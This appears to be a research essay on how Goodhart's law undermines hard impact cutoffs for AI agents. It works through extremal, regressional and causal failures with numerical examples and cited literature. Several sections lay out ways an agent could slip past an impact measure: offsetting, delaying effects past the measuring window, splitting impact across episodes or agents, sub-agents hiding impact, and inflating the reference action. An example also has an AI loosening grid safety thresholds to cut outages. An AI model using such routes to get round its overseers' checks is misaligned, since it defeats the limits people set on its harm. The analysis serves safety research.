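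Their first theorem states that if the robot's optimization converges to a final state, every attribute that the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes. This would improve the robot's score, so the optimization couldn't have converged. The argument for boundary plans has the same structure, with any unused impact allowance in place of the freed resources.

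Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, reached when each attribute is at 5. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, the system maximizes it by raising those two to 7.07 each and leaving the other two at zero. The total is then 14.1, so the designers lose almost a third of the possible value even though the system fully optimizes the objective they set.

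The theorem applies to a hard threshold if we treat freedom from disruption as the omitted attribute. The agent's objective ignores this attribute while impact is below the cutoff, and the cutoff sets the lowest level to which the agent may reduce it. The theorem then predicts a boundary plan, provided the agent can trade the omitted attribute for a higher score. Here, that condition means the frontier rises all the way to the cutoff.

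The loss isn't necessarily large. The second theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) gives conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective makes people arbitrarily badly off. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This happens, for instance, when each attribute becomes less valuable or takes more resources to increase as there is more of it. Second, the omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. A reviewer on the paper's NeurIPS page said roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad.

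A well-placed cutoff keeps the agent out of that part of the space. In the running example, every permitted plan with some impact is worth more to the designers than doing nothing. Even if the harm formula continued past 10, a plan's value would become negative only at an impact of 11.7. So the first theorem supports the prediction that the agent settles at the cutoff, and the second explains why a cutoff below 10 prevents the worst losses.

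The protection is weaker when the impact reading combines many attributes, because a cutoff on their total doesn't limit each one separately. Suppose the reading is the sum of the changes to ten attributes, and the harm to each is 0.05 times the square of its change. If the cutoff allows a total change of 9, spreading it evenly causes a total harm of 0.41, but concentrating it in one attribute causes 4.05. If changing that attribute raises the task score most per unit of impact, the agent has good reason to concentrate the change there.

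Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered a robot that leaves unchanged every attribute its objective doesn't mention. If the objective correctly values the attributes it does mention, every gain in the objective is an equal gain for people. This is like a cutoff of zero on all side effects, and it removes overoptimization. Raising the cutoff allows the agent to do more, but also allows the objective and people's interests to diverge. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expected that it would be hard to keep a large and unknown set of attributes constant. The NeurIPS meta-review also noted a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. The model assumes tidier trade-offs than most real tasks offer, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

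Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent whose objective judges only outcomes causes a catastrophe unless that objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In their example, an AI maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when sensor readings cross safety thresholds, so the AI loosens the thresholds. Designers can prevent any one such failure once they know about it, but there are too many possible failures to list.

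The proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good other outcomes are, or at least nothing about those outside the same cluster. Supporters of impact measures hope that catastrophes have large impact in common, so that one rule can exclude most of them. If they are right, the assumption fails and the lower bound on information doesn't apply. But such a rule still wouldn't prevent lesser harm below the cutoff.

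Marklund and colleagues also proved that, with some objectives containing only a little information, an agent can do better than any policy chosen without knowledge of the world or of people's preferences, if designers limit its capabilities enough. They call this Goldilocks' law. The agent that performs best when it compares about 100 plans shows the same pattern, although its objective leads to unnecessary harm rather than catastrophe.

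### Objections to the extremal label

A boundary plan, with an impact of 9, is extreme among permitted plans, even though catastrophes begin at 10 and can be far larger. It has the highest task score of any permitted plan, and the agent is maximizing that score. If low-impact plans are much more common, a boundary plan is also rare, since only about one permitted plan in 10,000 has an impact above 8.41.

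Some definitions of extremal Goodhart don't depend on size. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) calls an effect extremal if, past a threshold, further optimization of the proxy makes the real outcome worse. In the running example with mostly low-impact plans, that threshold comes at about 100 plans. This definition offers limited support, though, because the paper also uses "regressional" for a correlation that breaks under strong optimization, which Demski and Garrabrant would call extremal.

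A more technical objection is that an impact cutoff selects in the opposite direction from Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator, which sets a minimum for the metric. The cutoff removes plans with high impact readings. If the metric is the impact reading, the cutoff reduces selection for high values, so there seems to be no reason to expect an extremal effect.

The objection is correct about the impact reading, but the agent selects plans by their task score. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the search keeps only the permitted plans that reach a minimum task score, and then raises that minimum. If all permitted impacts are equally common, the remaining plans have an average net value of 2.65 with no minimum, 2.89 with a minimum of 3, 2.58 with a minimum of 5, and 1.95 with a minimum of 6, which only the boundary plan reaches. Mild selection on the score therefore helps the designers, but strong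 selection leaves them worse off than no selection, as in extremal Goodhart.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls it "strong Goodhart" when the expected value of the goal falls as selection on the metric becomes stricter, and "weak Goodhart" when further optimization only becomes useless. The paper attributes the difference to how often very large discrepancies between goal and metric occur, compared with very large values of the goal. In the running example, the discrepancy is the harm, which never exceeds 4.05 among permitted plans. The goal declines there for the simpler reason that the plans with the highest scores also do the most harm.

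The most serious objection is that a boundary plan may be what the designers asked for. If impact penalties are there to help prevent catastrophic actions, as *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* puts it, then a plan with an impact of 9 is acceptable. If the designers care only about finishing the task and avoiding catastrophe, their goal equals the task score for every permitted plan. The proxy and the goal then agree at the cutoff, so there is no Goodhart failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that Goodhart mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful, and that their effects depend on the measure, the environment and the available choices.

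The objection succeeds for such designers, and also for designers who care somewhat about lesser harm. If the true harm in the running example were 0.0185i² instead of 0.05i², their best available plan would have an impact of 9. If the harm were even lower, they would want a higher cutoff if catastrophe weren't so close. A boundary plan is a failure only if the last unit of impact adds more harm than task score, as it does at a cutoff of 9 in the original example.

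Whether designers would be content with preventing only catastrophes depends on what they use the AI for. Most commercial uses are closer to the better widget that Wei Dai mentioned in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* than to work on existential risk. For these uses, designers also want to avoid harm below the cutoff, even if that isn't part of the penalty's stated purpose.

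Designers may also accept an impact of 9 as an upper limit without accepting it as the normal result. If permitted plans have an average impact of about 1, as in the example with mostly low-impact plans, the average harm is 0.10. Someone who watched a weak agent would conclude that permitted plans are nearly harmless, and might approve the cutoff for that reason. A strong agent under the same rule causes harm of 4.05 each time, about 40 times as much. The low average harm that made the cutoff look acceptable does not hold under strong optimization, even though every plan is within the limit.

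## Regressional Goodhart: measurement error at the cutoff, and how large a safety margin must be

So far, every impact reading has equaled the true impact. Real measurements have errors, and regressional Goodhart covers the simplest kind, in which the reading is the true impact plus a random error. Suppose the errors in the running example are independent across plans and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The cutoff of 9 now applies to the reading, while catastrophe still begins at a true impact of 10.

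### Selection for underestimated impact

Measurement noise alone doesn't push the agent's choices toward the cutoff. Suppose the true impacts of the available plans are spread evenly between 0 and 20, and the task score is unrelated to impact. The agent then in effect picks a permitted plan at random. The chosen plan's measured impact averages 4.4, and more search doesn't raise that average.

The noise also causes the same plan's true impact to exceed its reading slightly, averaging 4.6, because a plan is more likely to pass the test if the measure underestimates its impact. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, describe this bias for maintenance schedules and medical treatments that have to stay within a budget. Even if each cost estimate is right on average, options with underestimated costs are overrepresented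 among those that pass the budget test. Kim and Jang treat this as a case of the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler described in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) for decisions based on estimated values.

The bias is larger when the task score rises with impact. In the running example, the agent picks the plan with the highest true impact among those measured at 9 or less, and a high-impact plan is most likely to pass the test when its impact is greatly underestimated. The table gives the median true impact of the winning plan, the average measured impact of a permitted plan with that true impact, and the probability that the winning plan is catastrophic.

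| Plans compared | True impact of the winner | Its reading | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 8% |
| 200 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 57% |
| 2,000 | 11.1 | 8.6 | over 99.9% |

If impact were measured exactly, a search through 2,000 plans would typically end at an impact of 8.99 and could never end above 9. If the task score were unrelated to impact, the chance of catastrophe would stay at 0.9% however long the agent searched. The search therefore moves toward the cutoff because the task score rises with impact, and the measurement noise determines how far past the cutoff the chosen plan's true impact lies.

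### The size of the margin

A plan with a true impact of 10 reads as permitted if its error is −1 or lower, which happens with probability 16%. If the agent comes across 10 such plans, the chance that at least one reads as permitted is 1 − 0.84^10, or 82%. With 100 such plans, it is nearly certain. In the running example, the agent would choose a plan misread in this way over any safe plan, because a plan with an impact of 10 scores 6.32 and every safe plan scores less. In other tasks a safe plan might score higher, so these figures are upper limits on the chance that the agent chooses one of the misread plans.

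To keep the chance of any of n catastrophic candidates slipping through at 1%, we can allow each one a chance of only about 0.01/n. With 100 candidates, that is one in 10,000. A normal error falls more than 3.72 standard deviations below zero with that probability, so the margin must be 3.72 and the cutoff near 6.3. With 10,000 candidates, the margin is 4.75 and the cutoff is near 5.2. A hundred times as many catastrophic candidates therefore require only about one more unit of margin.

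Here n is the number of catastrophic plans with impacts close to 10, which may be small. The buffer Turner hopes for between reasonable and catastrophic plans would keep it low. If impacts average about 1 and become exponentially rarer as they increase, only one plan in 22,000 is catastrophic, and one in 390,000 is both catastrophic and measured as permitted. An agent that compares 10,000 plans then has a 2.5% chance of finding a catastrophic plan that is measured as permitted, and an agent that compares a million has a 92% chance.

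The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but similar plans probably share some of their error. If all the catastrophic candidates had the same error, the chance would stay at 16% however many there were, and a cutoff of 7.7 would reduce it to 1%. Assuming independence is therefore the more cautious way to set the margin.

### Margins that hold on average and fail for the chosen plan

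Designers might try to set the margin by measuring how often readings are wrong for a random sample of plans. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, tested this approach on engineering problems. They replaced a real requirement, such as a minimum product flow from a chemical plant, with a learned approximation. They then added a margin that covered the approximation's error for about 90% of random designs, and used an optimizer to search for the best design that met the approximate requirement with this margin.

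The margin worked for random designs in all 30 runs. For the designs that the optimizer returned, it covered less than 90% of them in 26 runs, and only 17% in the worst run. In a separate test on a chemical reactor, a chemical plant and a water network, between 37% and 51% of returned designs broke the real requirement without the margin, compared with between 35% and 49% with it.

Thind and colleagues also tested the margin on random designs that were as close to the approximate limit as the returned designs but that the optimizer hadn't chosen. In almost every run, the margin covered these random designs more often than the returned ones, by 12 to 70 percentage points. Much of the failure therefore comes from the optimizer's choice of designs, not just from their closeness to the limit.

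A safety margin that covers nearly all random designs can still fail for the design an optimizer chooses. Suppose a design consists of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1. The real requirement is u + v ≤ 1, but the approximation ignores u and requires only v ≤ 1. With a margin q, the approximate requirement becomes v ≤ 1 − q. An optimizer that maximizes both numbers picks u = 1 and v = 1 − q, which breaks the real requirement for every q below 1. Even a margin of 0.99, which covers 99% of random designs, does not prevent this.

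The approximation errs systematically in particular places, and the optimizer's objective can lead it there, so the failure is partly extremal. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) makes the related point that aggressive optimization moves choices away from the region where estimates are reliable. A standard deviation measured on ordinary plans may therefore be too low for plans near the cutoff. If it were 2 there instead of 1, the margin for 100 catastrophic candidates would double to 7.4, and the cutoff would fall to 2.6.

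### Why this variant is called benign

Garrabrant considered regressional Goodhart the hardest of the four variants to avoid, but also by far the most benign. He reasoned that the option with the highest proxy value will probably turn out worse than its estimate, but no other option has a higher expected value.

The entry *Optimizer's curse* on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes an example from Smith and Winkler in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option will be disappointed by that amount on average, but has lost nothing, because the other two are also worth zero. In a correction to their paper's figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. Under a hard threshold,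 a strong search leaves the agent with many leading candidates of nearly equal score, so errors have more influence on which one wins.

Calling this benign assumes that a small error does little damage. If the harm formula in the running example continued past 10, mistaking an impact of 10 for one of 9 would reduce the plan's net value from 1.95 to 1.32. With a catastrophe at 10, the same mistake does more harm than the value of any task could offset.

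Garrabrant's argument also concerns error in the quantity that someone maximizes. If the errors are normal, adding more options of the same kind doesn't lower the expected value of the option that looks best. Under a hard threshold, the error instead affects the test that plans have to pass. Each additional catastrophic plan adds another chance that one will pass by mistake, and the agent then prefers that plan because of its high score.

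### Errors with heavy tails

The margins above assume normally distributed errors, so very large errors are extremely rare. The next table compares the normal distribution with two others that have the same standard deviation of 1. The chance of an error beyond a given size falls exponentially with that size in the double exponential distribution, but only as the inverse cube of the size in the power-law distribution (a Student's t with three degrees of freedom). Each entry is the margin that keeps a catastrophic plan's chance of passing at 1%.

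| Catastrophic candidates | Normal | Double exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 12.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.8 | 9.3 | 59.5 |

Since catastrophe begins at 10, a margin above 10 would put the cutoff below zero. With power-law errors, 100 catastrophic candidates are enough to require such a margin. Yet the power-law measure would look the safest of the three in a simple test with one plan of impact 10 and a margin of 1. The plan would pass with a probability of 9% under power-law errors, 12% under double exponential errors and 16% under normal errors.

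The margin grows faster with the number of random draws, n, when the errors have heavier tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives an upper bound on the best of n draws that grows like (log n)^(1/θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail. The value of θ is 2 for normal errors and 1 for exponential errors. Power-law errors fall outside this family, and their margin grows like a power of n.

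El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed how such tails affect a proxy that equals the goal plus an independent error. With normal errors, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates falls to zero, but extremely slowly. With power-law errors and a goal that has a maximum, stricter selection at first improves the expected goal, then worsens it until the result is no better than with no selection. They suggest that even if proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates can be counterproductive.

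At a cutoff, low impact is the goal and a low reading is the proxy, so a lower cutoff selects more strictly. Suppose again that plans have impacts spread evenly from 0 to 20, and that no one has yet searched among them for a high score. With normal errors, the share of permitted plans that are catastrophic falls from 0.9% at a cutoff of 9 to about one in a million at 6, and keeps falling at lower cutoffs. With power-law errors, it falls from 0.7% at 9 to 0.1% at 6 and 0.06% at 3, then rises to 0.25% at 0. It rises because few plans truly have so little impact, so more of those that pass do so through large measurement errors.

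Some of the assumptions behind El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result hold for impact cutoffs. Their goal has a maximum, and so does low impact, since no plan can have an impact below zero. The cutoff limits only the readings, so it doesn't exclude plans with a high true impact and a large underestimate. Other assumptions fit less well. Their theorems describe selection that becomes stricter without limit, but a cutoff can't usefully go below the reading for doing nothing. Their errors can also be arbitrarily large, whereas a measure that never gives readings below zero can underestimate an impact of 10 by at most 10. This limit doesn't help when an underestimate of 1 is enough for a plan to pass.

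The assumption of independence is the most doubtful, because measurement error will probably be larger for large and unfamiliar plans. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption and call Goodhart's law "benign" when proxy and goal become uncorrelated under selection but the goal still reaches its maximum. If goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, Goodhart's law is benign even when the two are dependent.

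Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example with heavy-tailed errors in which the proxy overestimates bad options the most. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. This qualifies the view in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that relative tail thickness mainly decides the outcome. An impact measure poses the equivalent danger if it underestimates the most harmful plans the most. A safety margin based on the average error size gives little protection against this.

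There is little direct evidence about how heavy-tailed a real impact measure would be. The closest comes from reward models, which are trained to predict human judgments of text, much as a learned impact measure might predict human judgments of impact. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) sampled the scores that two reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. Most sets of scores looked roughly normally distributed, though one was ambiguous. Kwa et al. did not measure the errors, and they warn that future reward models could have heavy-tailed errors. They also note that errors on a finite set of texts can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but may behave as if they were over the range that matters.

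Designers who don't know the shape of the tail could set the margin with Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a given standard deviation. It states that the probability of an error k or more standard deviations below its mean is at most 1/(1 + k²). Guaranteeing a probability of at most 1% for a single catastrophic candidate requires k = 9.95, which would put the cutoff at 0.05. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) used the inequality to train simulated robots with a 2% limit on the chance of exceeding a cost budget. In 82 of 90 runs the robots stayed below the limit, usually far below it, but they gave up some reward to do so.

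### What better measurement and a lower cutoff achieve

Designers can deal with measurement error by reducing it or by lowering the cutoff. The required margin is proportional to the standard deviation of the error, so halving the standard deviation halves the margin. For 100 catastrophic candidates and normally distributed errors, the cutoff could then rise from 6.3 to 8.1. Averaging four independent readings of each plan would halve the standard deviation, but averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs between readings. If all four readings omit the same kind of impact, the average will omit it too.

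Measuring only the chosen plan again may take less work. The winner among 2,000 plans had a true impact of about 11.1, and an independent second reading would put it at 9 or less only 2% of the time. This check stops being useful if the agent can submit one plan after another until one passes, because the agent would then be selecting for errors in the second reading too.

Thind and colleagues propose setting the margin by testing designs the optimizer returns instead of random ones. In their main test, the target was a failure rate of at most 12%, and a margin passed if no more than 19 of 300 returned designs broke the real requirement. They then checked 22 of the passing margins on new problems, and the highest failure rate was 5%. The procedure needed 1,800 checks of the real requirement for a single setting, which they could run in a simulator. Designers of an impact cutoff would need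 an equally reliable way to determine the true impact of hundreds of near-catastrophic plans without carrying them out.

Larger margins also make the system less useful. When Thind and colleagues raised the target coverage of random designs from 90% to 99%, one type of approximation finally covered its returned designs, but the results were 20% to 26% worse. The other type, a neural network, still fell short by 3 to 23 percentage points.

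Kim and Jang recommend limiting the probability of exceeding the budget instead of subtracting a fixed number of standard deviations, because people can say what probability they would tolerate. They estimate this probability from samples of each option's cost, and their guarantee weakens only with the logarithm of the number of options. With 1,000 independent samples per option, the true probability could exceed the tolerated one by up to 7 percentage points for 100 options and 8.5 points for 10,000, at 99% confidence. An excess of that size may be acceptable for a maintenance budget, but not where exceeding the budget would be catastrophic. Reducing it to half a point for 100 options would take about 200,000 samples per option.

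None of these repairs stops the agent from choosing a plan whose measured impact is close to the cutoff. With the cutoff at 6.3 and normally distributed errors, the search through 2,000 plans has a 0.2% chance of ending in catastrophe, down from near certainty. But the winning plan still has a measured impact of about 5.9 and a true impact of about 8.4.

In the running example, the lower cutoff also reduces ordinary harm, but only because the designers' preferred impact happens to be 4.64. Better measurement can have the opposite effect if designers use it to raise the cutoff. With a perfect measure, they could safely set the cutoff at 9.9. The agent would then choose a plan with an impact of 9.9, which does 4.90 of harm and is worth 1.39 to the designers, less than the 1.95 at a cutoff of 9.

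## Causal Goodhart: plans that lower the impact reading but not the harm

Random error makes some impact readings too low, but a plan can also contain a step that lowers its own reading. Suppose a construction project drains a lake for a year and refills it a week before anyone measures the water level. An impact measure that compares the level before and after the project would give a reading of zero, although all the fish have died. Repeating the measurement wouldn't help, because the water level was measured correctly.

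In causal Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen without any uncertainty or misunderstanding about how the two are related. In their example, a regulator uses a model of wind speeds to build windmills. Enough windmills in one area change the wind there, and the model no longer fits.

### Three causal structures

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of causal failure by the variable that someone intervenes on.

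The first is a shared cause of the goal (low harm) and the metric (a low reading). Suppose the reading depends on a plan's consumption of electricity and material, and the plan's scale affects both consumption and harm. Suppose also that scale has a variance of 4, and that consumption and harm each equal scale plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The correlation between consumption and harm is then 0.8. An agent that keeps every plan at the same small scale reduces this correlation to zero. Average harm also falls, so this is the mildest of the three. But among these small plans, a lower reading no longer indicates less harm, since a project that uses little electricity can still release a poison.

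An agent can also intervene on an intermediary, a variable on the path from the goal to the metric. Draining the lake lowers the water level, which determines the reading. The agent can then refill the lake, which sets the level directly, so the reading no longer gives information about what the draining did.

Metric manipulation changes only the metric. Turner's original definition of AUP had to guard against this because it divides each penalty by the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, to give penalties a meaningful unit. An agent that doubled the reference action's impact would halve its later readings without changing what its plans do. Turner therefore proposed a penalty of 1.01, more than any possible task score, for any action expected to raise the reference impact.

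These failures can overlap with extremal Goodhart, because an agent that compares plans and takes the best one is selecting. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the same mistakes about causes can lead to extremal or regressional effects when someone selects instead of intervening. If few plans refill the lake, a weak search will rarely find one but a strong search will, much as in extremal Goodhart. The causal label is still useful because it identifies a particular step in the plan, which designers can look for at any level of impact. If the agent takes that step to get past the designers' check, the failure is also adversarial.

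### Offsetting and the choice of baseline

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* discusses an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks there, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. After collecting its reward, the agent can remove the deviation by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

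The table gives the reading for each choice under three baselines, counting one unit whenever the vase's fate differs from the baseline. The true harm is zero if the agent keeps the vase and one broken vase if it puts the vase back.

| Baseline | Agent keeps the vase | Agent puts it back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 1 |
| Inaction from the start | 1 | 0 |
| Inaction from each step onward, added up | 1 | 2 |

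Measuring impact against inaction from the start ranks the two plans in the wrong order. Measuring against the starting state ranks them correctly here, but also encourages the agent to block other people's changes. AUP uses the last baseline, called stepwise, and adds up the absolute changes, so no later action can reduce the total. If a plan changes the world by 20 units and then reverses 19 of them, comparing the start with the end gives a reading of 1, while the cumulative reading is 39.

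Cumulative accounting also discourages cleaning up. In another example from the literature, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. With a stepwise baseline and a forecast of later effects, the agent is penalized for the vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't cancel the penalty. A hard threshold makes this worse, because an agent that has accidentally used 8 of its 9 units can't carry out a repair that would add 2 more, even if the repair would undo all the damage.

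In an online discussion with Turner, one commenter defended some offsetting for this reason. Suppose cooling a data center would double the nitrogen in the atmosphere. The commenter wanted the agent to build machines to bring it back to normal, if it could do so cheaply. In reply to a more extreme case, where an agent turns the world into diamond mines and then restores it, Turner said that a low-impact agent shouldn't make a mess that needs cleaning up. Turner's rule is reasonable for messes the agent can foresee, but it leaves accidents unrepaired.

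*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* suggests using a causal graph to tell good offsetting from bad. The agent should not undo consequences of completing the task, such as the intact vase on the conveyor belt, but it may undo effects that were only a means to the task, such as the open door. This requires a graph of how the environment works and a task with a definite goal state. The paper leaves the problem open for tasks that earn reward continuously.

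A baseline can also make readings too high. In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually makes the world differ from what it would have been, so a hard threshold could rule out every useful plan. The paper discusses comparing probabilities instead of single histories. If storms are as likely with the plan as without it, the plan has no impact on storms, even though individual storms will occur on different days. According to the paper, no known impact measure had put this idea into practice.

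### Effects after the measuring period

A plan might cause a leak that has one unit of impact a year for 50 years. If the measure covers only the first five years, the reading is 5, below a cutoff of 9, while the total impact is 50. Extending the period to ten years raises the reading to 10 and excludes the plan. Keeping the five-year period and lowering the cutoff to 4 would also exclude it, but would exclude every harmless plan with a reading of 5 as well. A leak that starts in the sixth year would still have a reading of zero.

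The period is especially important with the stepwise baseline, which compares each action only with inaction from the previous moment and so misses delayed effects unless the measure includes a forecast. The forecast must assume something about what the agent does next. AUP assumes that the agent does nothing further, and *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* objects that a robot that jumps could then never plan its landing. The forecast would count a crash as an effect of the jump, even though the robot would have avoided it.

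AUP evaluates plans over a long but finite period, such as 100 years in Turner's example. He listed delaying an impact until after this period ends as one known way around the penalty, and noted that the penalty covers less and less of the long term as the end approaches. An infinite period would probably make the reference action's long-term impact zero, and AUP divides by that impact.

### One effect divided among episodes or agents

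Suppose an agent works in ten episodes, each with its own cutoff of 9 and a reading of 8. All ten pass, but their readings total 80. If the effects accumulate in the same part of the world, the total passes the catastrophe threshold of 10 during the second episode. Eighty episodes with a reading of 1 would have the same total, so this can happen even when every reading is far below the cutoff.

Lowering the cutoff for each episode helps only if designers know how many episodes there will be. To keep the total below 10, the cutoff for each episode must be below 1 if there are ten episodes and below 0.1 if there are a hundred. A cutoff on the running total works for any number of episodes. People who split up their activity to stay under a legal limit create the same problem for regulators, though they do so deliberately.

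Turner added a running total of penalties to AUP after considering an agent that expects each press of a button to add 0.5 to its task score and 0.1 to its penalty. The agent would never plan more than five presses. But if the presses kept failing and the agent ignored past penalties, it could go on pressing forever, because each new plan would start with a penalty of zero. AUP therefore counts past penalties against any plan that involves further action. The total still resets at the end of each long period, and it covers only one agent.

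Dividing an effect among several agents also raises the question of whether their budgets add up. In a comment reproduced in *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI would more likely fail gradually than suddenly, with the world drifting off course over months or years as AI made it change faster than people could follow. He asked in what sense this outcome involves more impact than what people want their AI systems to do.

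Turner answered that a solution to low impact would keep each agent from pushing the world in a given direction by more than a small amount. He added that, with a good measure, the combined effect of several agents would not exceed the sum of their budgets. That property would be valuable, but ten agents with a budget of 9 each could still have a combined impact of 90, so someone also has to limit the number of agents or give them a shared budget. It also doesn't fully answer Christiano, since people may have wanted every one of the changes that together take the world off course.

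Some impact measures can give a low reading even when the actual impact is high. *high impact from low impact continued* examines a proposal to get a large, useful effect from two low-impact AIs, for instance by having them supply the coordinates for a laser aimed at an asteroid. Each AI must have a low impact if the other is assumed to be switched off. Neither contribution does anything alone, so both readings can be close to zero while the joint effect is enormous.

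The designers in this proposal want the joint effect, but the same definition also allows effects they don't want. The first AI could build a robot that supplies the right coordinates if the second AI is off and does something else if it is on. The measure constrains the robot's behavior only when the second AI is off, but in practice the second AI will be on. To prevent this, designers would have to measure the AIs' impact together, under the conditions in which they will actually run.

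### The sub-agent objection

Another commenter in the discussion with Turner proposed a scenario that he thought no low-impact method could handle. An agent creates a sub-agent with almost no loss of performance on its task. The sub-agent gradually takes over the universe while keeping the first agent's impact measure from registering any change. It uses only resources that would otherwise be wasted, such as the output of distant stars.

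Turner replied that AUP would register the sub-agent, because AUP measures changes in the ability to pursue goals and doesn't rely on a list of visible effects. The first agent would be less able to achieve other goals if it couldn't use the sub-agent, since it would have fewer resources available, and more able to achieve them if it could. AUP penalizes both changes.

The commenter answered that the sub-agent could replace whatever it took and help any agent it hindered just enough to cancel the effect. Turner then relied on intent verification, an additional rule that rejects actions that do not advance the task compared with doing nothing. The commenter objected that the sub-agent could also help slightly with the task. Turner thought some version of the rule would still exclude it, but acknowledged open questions about how to divide a plan into small enough actions.

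Turner's first reply is a strong answer to the objection about a sub-agent that only hides, and it shows the advantage of measuring abilities instead of particular features of the world. The later replies are weaker because they depend on a rule that nobody had fully worked out. An analysis of AUP's formula afterwards also found loopholes for agents powerful enough to build sub-agents. For example, an agent could build a sub-agent slightly worse than itself at an auxiliary goal, which would keep the penalty for that goal low while the sub-agent pursued it.

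### Where the readings fall

In all these cases, true impact can be large while the reading lies anywhere below the cutoff. The reading is 0 for the drained lake, 5 for the leak, and 8 or 1 for the divided project, depending on the number of episodes. Causal Goodhart therefore doesn't predict that readings cluster at the cutoff. Where they do cluster there, the cause is the rising task score together with the limit.

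The running example shows how the two interact. Suppose the agent can lower its reading without reducing the harm, at a cost of 0.2 in task score for each unit. It then raises its true impact until one more unit adds only 0.2 to the score:

1/√i = 0.2, which gives i = 25.

With a cutoff of 9, the agent removes 16 units from the reading. Its score is 10 − 3.2 = 6.8, better than the 6 it would get from an honest boundary plan. The reading is exactly 9, but the true impact is far beyond the point where catastrophe begins. If the agent could instead remove the whole reading in one step, for a fixed deduction from its score, the reading would be 0.

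Moving the cutoff doesn't change the true impact here. With a cutoff of 4, the agent removes 21 units from the reading instead of 16, and the true impact is still 25. A scaled penalty doesn't reduce the true impact either. If the penalty is more than 0.2 per unit, the agent lowers the reading to zero and again chooses a true impact of 25. If it is less, the agent doesn't lower the reading and chooses an even higher impact.

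The repair has to change what the measure counts, over what period and against what baseline, so that the reading is harder to lower without reducing the harm. If the lake's reading included the fish, refilling the lake would no longer bring the reading to zero. In the running example, the shadow price at a cutoff of 9 is a third of a point per unit. Once lowering the reading by one unit loses the agent more than that, the agent goes back to the honest boundary plan, which has a true impact of 9.

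## Adversarial Goodhart: agents that respond to a known cutoff

When a government sets a numerical limit, people who know about it often end up just inside it. Adversarial Goodhart attributes this to people with their own aims who learn what the regulator measures and adjust to it. It is the main alternative to the extremal explanation, because both predict plans at or just below the cutoff. It also has the most direct evidence from real cutoffs, since economists have looked for such clusters in tax returns and company records.

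### People and firms near a limit

*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) studied about a million Pakistani income tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008. Each tax bracket had its own rate, which applied to a person's whole income. At 300,000 rupees, the rate for self-employed people rose by 2.5 percentage points, so earning slightly above that amount increased a person's tax by about 7,500 rupees. Economists call such a jump a notch. A hard impact threshold is a notch so large that no plan above it is worth choosing.

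Self-employed people's reported incomes clustered just below the notches, and fewer than expected fell just above them. Larger jumps in tax produced larger clusters. Part of the clustering was unrelated to tax, because almost 60% of self-employed people reported their income in whole thousands and the notches were at round numbers. Kleven and Waseem therefore separately analyzed the people who didn't round, and compared the notches with similar round numbers where the tax rate stayed the same. An experimenter who finds an AI's plans clustered at an impact of 9 should likewise check whether they also cluster there without a cutoff.

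Just above each notch is a range of incomes that nobody should choose, since earning less would leave more money after tax. Yet about 90% of wage earners in these ranges, and 50% to 80% of self-employed people, didn't respond to the notch. Kleven and Waseem estimate that without inattention, switching costs and similar obstacles, the clusters just below the notches would have been ten times as large for wage earners and two to five times as large for the self-employed. People who had filed tax returns before made the mistake less often. An AI that compares thousands of plans would face few of these obstacles, so a strong optimizer would probably approach a cutoff more closely than these taxpayers did.

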